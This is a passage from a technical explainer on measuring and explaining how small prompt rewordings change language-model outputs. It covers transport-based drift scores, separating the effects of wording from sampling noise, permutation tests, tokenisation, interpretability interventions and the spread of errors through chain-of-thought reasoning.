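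Dividing each drift by its segment's weight would largely fix this, because the dose would then have a drift of 0.20 in an answer of any length. Li and colleagues' definition does not include this division, so a value of β that singles out the worst segment in a three-sentence summary may hardly do so in a long answer.

### Missing and added segments

Standard (balanced) transport has to match all the weight on both sides, even if a segment has no real counterpart. Suppose the perturbed output keeps the diagnosis and prognosis but omits the dose. Its two segments have a weight of 1/2 each, so the plan splits the clean output's dose segment equally between them. The dose's drift is (0.55 + 0.65)/6 = 0.20, three times as high as when the dose was changed rather than omitted. The omission therefore raises the score, although the plan pairs the dose with two unrelated statements.

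Added content causes more trouble. Suppose the perturbed output keeps all three claims, each at a cost of 0.05 from its counterpart, and adds a sentence about exercise that costs 0.60 to match with any of them. The four perturbed segments have a weight of 1/4 each, so every clean segment can match only 1/4 with its true partner and has to send the remaining 1/12 to the exercise sentence:

d = 0.05/4 + 0.60/12 = 0.0625

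All three faithful segments now score almost as badly as the altered dose did, and the invented sentence has no score because S²R² calculates drift only for clean segments. Adding up the costs by perturbed segment as well would reveal the invented sentence, because its drift would be 0.15, compared with 0.0125 for each of the others.

Partial and unbalanced transport allow weight to remain unmatched. Partial transport matches only a chosen amount. Unbalanced transport replaces the strict rule with a penalty:

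minimise Σᵤ Σᵥ Tᵤᵥ cᵤᵥ + τₐ D(row totals, a) + τ_b D(column totals, b)

D measures how far the matched amounts depart from the original weights, and τₐ and τ_b control how heavily those departures are penalized. The two answers' total weights can also differ, so every segment can have a weight of 1 regardless of how many segments each answer has.

In the simplest version, each unmatched segment adds a fixed penalty, and the method matches two segments only if the penalty for matching them is lower than the penalty for leaving both out. At 0.20 per unmatched segment, leaving out two adds 0.40. Matching the altered dose to the original adds only 0.20, so it counts as a change to the original, while unrelated segments, which would add 0.55 or more, stay unmatched. At 0.08 per unmatched segment, leaving out both doses adds only 0.16, so the same altered dose would count as one omission and one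 addition. The size of the penalty therefore partly determines which kind of change a study reports.

Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023) show in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* how much forced matching can matter. They checked automatic word matches in pairs of English sentences against human matches, using an F1 score that also rewards correctly leaving a word unmatched. The table gives the results, in percent, for the datasets with the most and the fewest unmatched words. The last three methods include a smoothing term that spreads the plan over more pairs, and the software then discards any match below a threshold.

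| Method | 63.8% of words unmatched | 8.3% unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 20.6 | 66.5 |
| Balanced, smoothed with threshold | 88.8 | 93.9 |
| Partial, smoothed with threshold | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Unbalanced, smoothed with threshold | 90.2 | 93.8 |

Even balanced transport works well once the software can discard weak matches, so discarding them matters more than the type of transport. Arase and colleagues tuned the thresholds and penalties on sentence pairs with human labels, and a study of drift would need similar labeled examples for segments. *Submodular Framework for Structured-Sparse Optimal Transport* (2024) instead uses unbalanced transport with a built-in limit on the number of matches.

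If S²R² used one of these methods, its drift formula would also have to penalize unmatched weight, or the software would have to report omissions separately. Under the current formula, an omitted dose would have no matches, so its row would contain only zeros and its drift would be 0, the same score as a perfectly preserved segment.

### Embeddings, order and segment boundaries

A cost based on cosine similarity inherits the embeddings' weakness with numbers and negation, so the measured drift can be almost zero when a dose has changed, even if the plan pairs the right segments. In one example from Clark and colleagues, a summary said that six police officers had been suspended "with pay", while the reference said "without pay". The summary's transport scores were high, but people gave it an average of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

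Hidden states can also make unrelated text look similar, because even random words often have a fairly high cosine similarity. Costs of 0.55 to 0.65 for unrelated segments may therefore be too high. Arase and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the average word vector from every embedding before they calculate costs, but the S²R² cost formula does not include this correction.

Transport also ignores the order of the segments, except where their vectors reflect it. When Clark and colleagues rearranged the clauses of a news summary, ROUGE-L fell by 20% but all three of their transport scores stayed the same. That is right for a news summary, but not for instructions such as "Stop the old tablets. Wait two weeks. Start the new ones." Those sentences could be dangerous in another order, and a score based on separate sentence embeddings would show no drift.

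Arase and colleagues add a penalty for matching words in distant positions:

κ × (i/n − j/m)²

Here i and j are the positions of the two words, n and m are the lengths of the sentences, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The same formula would work for segments, but it would penalise both harmless and harmful reordering. Li and colleagues give tolerance of reordering as one of their reasons for using transport.

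The result also depends on how the answers are split into segments. Splitting at punctuation divides "She has angina, takes 75 mg of aspirin, and should recover" into three segments. Without the commas, the sentence is a single segment, and the dose becomes a small part of one average. If all segments have equal weight, dividing a statement into more segments also increases its share of the total, whereas the length-based weights of Clark and colleagues keep that share about the same.

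Li and colleagues compared splitting text at punctuation with using a T5 language model to divide it by meaning. The T5 method took about 60 times as much computation, so they tested it on one eighth of two news datasets. The semantic loss fell over the first 600 training steps with both methods, but less smoothly with T5, which they attribute partly to its finer segments. The comparison does not show whether the two methods identify the same segments as damaged or produce equally robust models.

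### Extra weight for important content

Equal weights treat a dose and a polite closing sentence as equally important. The alternative that Li and colleagues propose, but have not tested, is to divide answers into individual factual statements and weight each one by its content:

wᵤ = Norm(α₁ × entity + α₂ × number + α₃ × relation + α₄ × centrality)

Each term in the brackets indicates whether the segment has that feature. Centrality covers statements central to the summary, such as its conclusion. The α values set the importance of each feature, and Norm rescales the weights so that they can replace the equal weights in the transport problem.

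Suppose all four α values are 1, the diagnosis and prognosis have one feature each, and the dose has two, a drug name and a number. The diagnosis and prognosis then have weights of 0.25 each, and the dose has a weight of 0.5. The dose's drift rises from 0.067 to 0.10. With β at 10, its share of the smooth maximum's gradient rises from 45% to about 55%.

The weights could also help reveal a missing number. If the perturbed output gives the dose only as "take aspirin daily", its dose segment has one feature instead of two, so all three perturbed segments weigh 1/3. The clean dose segment still weighs 1/2, so a third of its weight must be matched to unrelated segments. Even if the cost of matching the two dose segments stays at 0.20, the drift rises to 0.167.

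But changing "75 mg" to "300 mg" leaves every feature the same, and so does adding "not". For these errors, the weights can only magnify a difference already present in the embeddings. A segment with none of the four features would get a weight of zero, so any change to it would not count. Li and colleagues say a later version of their paper will include rules for scoring symbolic mismatches. Such rules could compare numbers directly, which would catch a changed dose better than extra weight alone.

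### One reference text instead of two answers

The explanation so far assumes that the model has written two answers. According to the method section of their paper, Li and colleagues instead train with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the words of a fixed reference text one after another rather than continuing from its own output. They run the same text after the clean prompt and after the perturbed prompt, then compare the hidden states.

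This kind of drift shows how much the prompt changes the model's internal representation of the same words. It is still relevant to what the model would write, because the model calculates next-word probabilities from its hidden states. If a typo changes the hidden state just before "75 mg", it may also make "300 mg" more likely. However, averaging over the segment can make that change look smaller. And because the model is given "75 mg" as its next words either way, the comparison misses errors that build on one another, such as a wrong dose that leads to wrong advice about side effects.

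The shared text also removes most of the reason for using transport. Both sides have the same segments in the same order, so no segment can be missing, added or moved, and each one's natural partner is its own copy. Matching by position is one of the possible transport plans, so the best plan's total distance can never be larger than the total from position matching. It could be smaller only if the plan matched some segments with the wrong partners, which would understate the drift. Simple position matching would probably work as well here, or slightly better.

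The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead describes the step as generating clean and perturbed outputs and then computing the semantic loss. The method section is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and explains how the gradient passes through the hidden states. Li and colleagues plan to release their code once the paper is accepted, and it should show which description is correct.

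Researchers can still use the same formulas to compare two freely written answers after training. Matching segments is then useful, but missing, added and reordered segments cause problems again.

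## How is drift caused by wording told apart from chance?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a difference between one answer to the original prompt and one answer to a reworded version may be due to chance. To attribute drift to wording, researchers first need to know how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

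The most obvious cause of chance differences between answers is sampling. If a model gives the dose as "75" with probability 0.8 and "300" with probability 0.2, two answers to the same prompt will give different doses 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but answers can still vary because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order depending on which other prompts it is processing at the same time.

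Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much this changes token probabilities. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, with 2 to 16 prompts in a batch, and repeated each configuration 50 times. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and chips. It was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and much larger for those between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because a small change δ in a token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability p, changes p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

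Under greedy decoding, a shift this small changes the chosen token only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. But one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, and a long answer contains more near-ties.

Some models don't offer greedy decoding. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set GPT-5's temperature, so it compares three identical runs in which the model wrote test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

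### Repeated runs compared with reworded prompts

Two studies from 2026 measured variation from rewording and from chance using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared the words in answers to everyday requests, with 20 or 30 runs per prompt. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the brands that models with web search recommended to buyers, using about 6,000 repeated runs and about 6,000 with reworded prompts.

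| Model and setting | Items compared | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, temperature 0 | Words | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, temperature 0.7 | Words | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | Words | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0.7 | Words | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brands | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.29 |

Even at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave about five distinct answers in 20 runs of the same prompt, or seven in 30. Llama varied less, but it still varied even though Nicholson ran it on a single GPU with one prompt at a time. Fu and colleagues' explanation depends on other prompts in the batch, so it would not account for Llama's variation.

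The share of drift that chance could explain depends heavily on temperature. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's answers to reworded prompts fell 0.37 short of perfect similarity, and repeated runs of the same prompt fell 0.11 short, so less than a third of the difference would have appeared without rewording. At 0.7, the shortfalls were 0.56 and 0.48, so chance could account for about 86% of the difference. A study that sampled at 0.7 and compared single outputs by their words would mostly be measuring sampling noise. Nicholson's measure also counts harmless differences in wording between answers, so it shows little about whether their meaning changed.

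Rewording had a clearer effect on the brand recommendations. The 95% interval for similarity across reworded prompts runs from 0.22 to 0.36, well below the lowest figure for repeated runs. Rewording changed the list about as much as switching from one company's model to the other's, which gave a similarity of 0.33 on identical prompts. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. The comparison between rewording and repetition is not exact, because Jack and colleagues used 50 prompts for the repeated runs and several variants each of about 20 other prompts for the rewordings. Some variants, such as "recommend a CRM" and "compare top CRMs" (customer-management software), arguably ask for different things. The models also searched the web, so a new wording could retrieve different pages.

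Chance matters much less in some tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that look at images of a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeated calls, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

### A permutation test for two sets of outputs

The size of the gap between repeated and reworded runs can itself be due to chance when there are only a few outputs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a test for this, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. They corrected part of the procedure in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which gives these steps:

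1. Sample k outputs for the original prompt and k for the perturbed prompt.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of clean outputs, which gives k(k − 1)/2 scores, and of every clean output with every perturbed output, which gives k² scores. Rauba and colleagues use the cosine similarity of embeddings.
3. Compute a statistic T that measures how far the two collections of scores differ. Their usual choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
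4. Pool all 2k outputs, divide them at random into two new groups of k, and compute T again. Repeat this B times.
5. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + number of random divisions with T at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B).

If the rewording has no effect, the labels "clean" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, and the observed T should be typical of the values from the random divisions. A small p-value means few random divisions separate the outputs as well as the real labels do.

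The 2024 version describes shuffling the similarity scores, and the correction is to shuffle whole outputs instead. The scores are not independent. With five outputs per set (k = 5), one unusual clean output affects four scores within the clean set and five between the sets. Shuffling whole outputs preserves these dependencies.

### Five outputs per prompt

Suppose a model answers the original question about Mrs Lee's aspirin five times and a misspelt version five times. For simplicity, two outputs have a similarity of 1 if they give the same dose and 0 if they don't. The statistic is the average similarity between outputs from the same set minus the average similarity between outputs from different sets.

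There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten outputs are labelled "clean", few enough to try them all. If all five clean outputs recommend 75 mg and all five perturbed outputs recommend 300 mg, the statistic is 1, its highest possible value. Swapping the two labels also gives 1, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is the lowest p-value possible with five outputs per prompt if swapping the labels leaves the statistic unchanged. Using more random divisions doesn't lower this minimum, because about one in 126 will reproduce the original grouping or the swapped one.

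A split with one exception per prompt is far from significant. If four clean outputs and one perturbed output recommend 75 mg, and the rest recommend 300 mg, the statistic is 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28. Of the 252 labellings, 52 give a statistic at least that large, so p = 0.21. With ten outputs per prompt and the same proportions, p would be 0.02. Five outputs per prompt are therefore enough to detect a complete reversal, but not this smaller change.

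Swapping the labels changes the statistic that Rauba and colleagues use, because it leaves out similarities within the perturbed set. With five outputs per prompt, its lowest possible p-value is 1/252, but it can miss a change that it would detect if the prompts were reversed. Suppose the original prompt produces five different doses, and the reworded prompt produces a sixth dose every time. All the scores within the clean set and between the two sets are 0, so T = 0 and p = 1. With the prompts reversed, p would be 1/252. Embedding similarities are rarely this extreme, but including the pairs within the perturbed set would avoid the problem.

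Testing many edits makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests of harmless edits at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 edits, the threshold becomes 0.0025. With a symmetric statistic, five outputs per prompt can't produce a p-value that low. Six outputs can, since their smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.0022, but only if the two sets of outputs separate perfectly.

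### Significance, size and importance

A low p-value is evidence that rewording changed the distribution of answers, but it does not show that the change was large or important. If a rewording makes a model consistently write "daily" instead of "once a day", the p-value will be very low with enough samples, even though the difference is harmless. Conversely, if two of 100 perturbed outputs and none of 100 clean outputs recommend a dangerous dose, p is about 0.5, although a 2% rate of dangerous advice would be serious.

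This method uses T as its effect size, but T is hard to interpret alone. In the 2024 version, Rauba and colleagues tested paraphrases on nine models. For GPT-3.5, 5% of the paraphrases had a p-value below 0.05, the rate expected by chance, yet the average T was 0.22. A T of 0.22 can therefore mean no detectable effect. The share was 15% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemma 2 9B, but GPT-4's share had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across repetitions, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

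The result also depends on the embedding model. Another of their tests put "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. With one embedding model, T was 0.21 and not significant. With three others, it was only 0.03 to 0.07 but significant at the 0.001 level. If an embedding barely changes when a dose changes, as the tests of similarity scores suggest is common, the permutation test will probably miss the changed dose too.

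### When the claim is about one kind of edit

Repeated runs of the same prompt are the right baseline for showing that wording matters at all. Showing that a model is especially sensitive to one kind of edit also requires a comparison with other edits, because any edit might have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be chance.

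They then reanalysed the data behind *The MedPerturb Dataset*, comparing each change of gender or style with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. This weakens the evidence that gender and style affect treatment advice more than ordinary paraphrases do. The advice may still be unstable, because ordinary paraphrases may change it just as often.

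### Splitting a model's uncertainty

A permutation test gives a verdict on one pair of prompts. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, estimate how much of a model's overall variation comes from wording. They sample several answers to each of several paraphrases, represent every answer as a vector, and add up the variance over all dimensions of the vectors. This total splits into two parts:

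total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the averages for each wording

Some of the variation in a model's answers remains when the prompt is fixed, while the variation between wordings is due to paraphrasing. Brittlebench runs each prompt only once, so it cannot separate the two.

Suppose a model answers two wordings of the aspirin question four times each, and an answer counts as 1 if it recommends 75 mg and 0 otherwise. One wording gives four 1s, and the other gives two 1s and two 0s. The variances within the wordings are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The wordings' mean scores, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. Wording therefore accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.1875, or one third.

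Some of that third is due to chance, because averages of a few random answers differ even if wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues estimate the share expected by chance as 1/n, where n is the number of answers per wording. This is accurate when there are many wordings, but for k wordings the formula above gives (k − 1)/(kn − 1), which is 1/7 in this example.

In Llama 2 7B, wording's share was above the 1/n baseline in every test, and higher for the chat version than for the base version. Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat version is more sensitive to wording, but this is doubtful. They add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which sets the share at 50% whenever all the answers are identical. If the reported figures are averages over questions, as they appear to be, a model that always gives the same answer would look highly sensitive.

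The results for calibration are stronger. Cox and colleagues tested whether uncertainty was higher when a model was wrong, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table shows AUROC, in percent, for two ways of using 12 samples per question. AUROC here is the probability that a wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a right one.

| Model and dataset | 12 answers to one wording | 2 answers to each of 6 wordings |
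|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Paraphrasing helped GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama but barely affected the base version. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six wordings gave an AUROC (a measure of how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones) of 84.9%, higher than 12 answers to one wording. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. A high AUROC does not show that a model is calibrated in the usual sense, which would mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. All three models are several generations old.

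### Designing a study of drift

A study should run each original prompt several times, even at temperature 0, with the same settings and over the same period as the perturbed prompts. Only drift beyond the differences among these repeated runs counts as an effect of wording, as in the 2025 study of patients' messages.

Each prompt also needs several rewordings, because one paraphrase may be unusually easy or hard. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how chance can look like an effect of wording when there are only a few. Features such as length and sentence structure seemed to explain 26% to 48% of the variation in how well models agreed when grading with different prompts, but random groupings of five paraphrases explained just as much.

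For a fixed number of samples, many wordings with two or three outputs each give a better estimate of a model's general sensitivity to wording than fewer wordings with more outputs each. But judging one particular edit takes ten or more outputs for each version of the prompt.

The average over rewordings describes what a typical user would experience, but it can hide one wording that reverses the advice, so a study should also report the worst case. If repeating an unchanged prompt alters the answer 5% of the time, ten rewordings that have no effect of their own will still produce at least one changed answer about 40% of the time. A study that tests ten rewordings should therefore compare the worst result with the worst of ten extra runs of the original prompt.

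## Why does a small change of wording alter the answer?

Rewording a prompt changes its tokens, which changes the model's hidden states, which can change which next token is most probable. If the model then writes a different token, the rest of the answer builds on it. Researchers have good causal evidence for the first and last of these steps, because they can change the tokens or insert an error while keeping everything else fixed. The evidence for the steps in between is mostly correlational, and the few interventions there gave very different results in different models.

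### Different tokens for the same word

A misspelling can change how the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, splits a word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". The harm from such errors depends partly on the tokeniser. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable, while those that use smaller pieces split a word and its misspelling more consistently.

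A tokeniser normally splits a given text the same way every time, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. The word "cat", for example, can be one token or two, "c" and "at". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from the split alone by splitting identical text in different ways. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, first with the text split at random into smaller tokens, and then with every character as its own token. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

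| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Only the split into tokens changed, so this is causal evidence that the split matters. But a random split affects words throughout the prompt, while a typo usually affects only one, so the new tokens from a single typo should do little harm in the more robust models. A different split can also help. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them, rather than from the left.

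Much of this robustness appears during instruction tuning. Before that stage, models given text split into characters often replied with misspelt nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models treat the split text as misspelt and continue in the same style, and that instruction tuning teaches a model that its answer need not imitate the question.

Other evidence on tokenisation is weaker. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do worse when the input contains a word that takes several tokens, such as "Ostriches". This is a correlation, and splitting may not be the cause, because rare words are more likely to be split and are also harder for other reasons. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that a small model trained on randomly split text correctly answered 41% of questions with keyboard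 errors, compared with 29% for a model trained on normal splits. Those figures are consistent with 17 and 12 correct answers out of 41, so the gain could be chance. When the input was split normally, the randomly trained model had slightly lower overall accuracy than the other model, at 36.2% compared with 37.5%.

### Shifts in the hidden states

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how much changing a prompt's tokens shifts the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B. They altered programming problems with random token splits or typos, then compared the hidden state at the end of each altered prompt with that of the original. As training progressed, the average shift shrank in most layers but grew in the last layer.

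The growth in the last layer is hard to interpret. That layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state. Because Jain and colleagues measure absolute distances, part of the growth may come from the rescaling.

A shift in the hidden states does not necessarily change the answer. But in a separate test with greedy decoding, Jain and colleagues split the same problems into different tokens, and the model wrote different programs. Some of these programs solved problems that the model had failed with the normal split. Changing the token split alone can therefore change the answer, but this test does not show which layers are responsible.

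Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. They asked the model to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They kept only the definitions for which the model named the right word, then inserted one random letter or digit into an important word in the definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 2B and to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

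Each layer of these models has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token separately. The units inside an MLP are called neurons. Tsuji and colleagues identified the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. To separate the effect of typos from that of tokenisation, they also compared these responses with the neurons' responses to correctly spelled text split into the same number of tokens.

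Switching off these "typo neurons" in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons did not lower it. Switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly spelt definitions, from 100% to 84%. The neurons matter for the task, but the experiment does not show that they specialise in repairing typos.

### Attention and value vectors

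In an attention sublayer, the model gives each earlier token a weight and adds up the tokens' value vectors, which carry their information, in those proportions. Rewording can change the weights, the value vectors or both. Li and colleagues separate the two effects for each segment of an output:

z′ᵤ − zᵤ ≈ Σᵥ (C′ᵤᵥ − Cᵤᵥ) mᵥ + Σᵥ C′ᵤᵥ (m′ᵥ − mᵥ)

Here zᵤ is the information that output segment u receives through attention, Cᵤᵥ is the share of u's attention that goes to source segment v, and mᵥ is v's average value vector. A prime marks the perturbed version. The first sum is the effect of shifted attention, and the second is the effect of changed value vectors.

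Suppose a sentence in a summary draws on two sentences in Mrs Lee's note, one about aspirin and one about blood pressure. For simplicity, their values are single numbers, 1 and 0, and their attention shares are 0.8 and 0.2. After a typo, the shares become 0.6 and 0.4, and the value of the aspirin sentence falls to 0.9. The weighted sum of the values falls from 0.8 to 0.54. The change in attention accounts for 0.20 of this drop, and the change in value accounts for 0.06.

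The division is not unique. If the first sum used the new values and the second used the old attention shares, the two parts would be −0.18 and −0.08. The formula is therefore useful for describing the change, but it does not determine how much of the change each effect caused.

Li and colleagues describe attention as a "diagnostic proxy" rather than a cause, because the output also depends on the value vectors and on later processing. Attention can shift without changing the answer if, for instance, the note mentions aspirin twice and the model attends to the other mention. To show that attention caused a flip, researchers would have to restore the original attention weights while the model processed the perturbed prompt, then check whether the original answer returned. S²R² limits the size of the LoRA adapter and does not control attention directly.

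### Interventions on flipped answers

*Fragile Reasoning* intervenes on models' hidden states and whole sublayers rather than their attention weights. It tests three instruction-tuned models on its 677 pairs of grade-school math problems, using greedy decoding.

| Result | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips after name changes | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips after number-format changes | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
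| Flips overall | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Average layer of first divergence, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| Average layer of first divergence, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Flips corrected by activation patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates for number formats look too high. A flip requires a correct answer to the original problem, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in that group. Yet *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites a study by Gan and colleagues in which Mistral 7B scored only 43.7% on the same benchmark, and typos lowered that score by just five points. The model versions and problems may differ between the studies. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" may also have led the model to write its answer in a form that the scoring software could not read.

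The study uses the logit lens to find where the two versions of a problem diverge. This method converts the hidden state at a middle layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model ended there. The first divergence is the earliest layer at which the most probable token differs between the versions. It came about two layers earlier in flipped pairs than in the others. This is only a correlation, and a weak one, since the layer of first divergence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

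The study also measures how often the gap between the two predictions widens from one layer to the next. This frequency was a better predictor for Mistral (0.68) and Llama (0.59) but a worse one for Qwen (0.56). In Mistral, the gap was about 1.7 times as large in flipped pairs as in stable pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some of this difference follows from the definition of a flipped pair, which ends in different answers.

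To get causal evidence, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the altered problem but, at one layer, replace the hidden states of the tokens that differ with those from the original problem. If the correct answer returns, those hidden states were enough to restore it. This worked for 43 of 60 flips in Llama but almost never in Mistral or Qwen. *Fragile Reasoning* concludes that the failures pass through a narrow part of Llama but are spread widely through the other two models.

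The near-zero results may instead reflect a problem with the patching. Replacing every changed token at the start of the network would in effect give the model the original problem again, which should restore most answers in any model. Zero successes in 60 therefore suggest that the patches missed part of the change, possibly because "$5" and "5 dollars" put the number in different positions, which makes it hard to match the hidden states one to one.

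Component ablation sets the output of one sublayer to zero. In Mistral, removing an attention sublayer corrected 27 of the 60 flips, and removing an MLP sublayer corrected 21. In Qwen, the numbers were 24 and 29. The study therefore treats attention as the main cause in Mistral and the MLPs as the main cause in Qwen. But with only 60 cases, chance could easily produce differences this small. In Llama, both kinds of ablation corrected many flips, and removing an MLP sublayer corrected 46 of the 60.

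Each flip also had about 30 chances to be corrected, one per layer, and removing a whole sublayer is a much larger disturbance than changing a name. Some corrections may therefore be luck. Applying the same ablations to problems the model failed in both versions would show how often this happens.

The repairs were much less successful than patching. One method corrected the hidden states as the model ran, using a steering vector (the average difference between the hidden states for original and perturbed problems). It fixed 12.2% of the flips in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Fine-tuning only the layers that seemed responsible did about as well, but directly editing Qwen's MLP weights made the results slightly worse.

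In Llama, patching corrected 72% of the sampled flips, but steering corrected only 12%. Patching uses hidden states from the original version of the same problem, which are not available when a user sends only the reworded version. Steering applies the same average correction to every problem, so its limited success suggests that the harmful shift varies between problems. Some fine-tuning methods target the systematic part of the shift.

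*Fragile Reasoning* classifies the failures as "localized" in Llama, "distributed" in Mistral and "entangled" in Qwen, and argues that these types predict how hard a failure is to repair. But each type comes from a single model, so the differences in difficulty could have other causes.

### How one error spreads through an answer

One changed token can do the most damage in chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before the final answer, because each step can depend on the ones before it.

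Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a grade-school math problem and asked them to finish it. The beginning was either correct or contained one of five kinds of alteration, with 100 problems for each kind. A wrong calculation lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average, but its effect varied greatly by model.

| Model | Accuracy after a correct start | Accuracy after a wrong calculation |
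|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this a typo and recalculated.

An error can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the model does not copy it. One problem was to work out how many squats someone would do if they added five each day. The statement that the problem's author "thinks 40+5=4" followed a correct solution. Ministral 8B did not use this false sum, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew, and answered 60 instead of 45.

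Omitted steps lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on average, and irrelevant extra steps by 0.4. Changing the units lowered it by 8.6 points, but this overstates the harm because many questions did not specify a unit. These tests changed only the start of the solution, so they are good causal evidence that early errors can spread, but they do not show how often rewording a prompt produces such an error.

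Longer reasoning gives an error more opportunities to spread, but also gives the model more opportunities to correct it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue that extra steps reduce the effect of a perturbation but can never remove it. In their mathematical model, each step computes a new state from the previous state and the prompt. If the prompt changes by δ, the resulting difference ε after K steps has an upper limit:

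‖ε‖ ≤ [Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)] × ‖δ‖

γ, assumed to be below 1, limits how much of a difference carries over from one step to the next. C limits how much the changed prompt adds to the difference at each step, and A is the largest difference after the first step, relative to the size of the change in the prompt.

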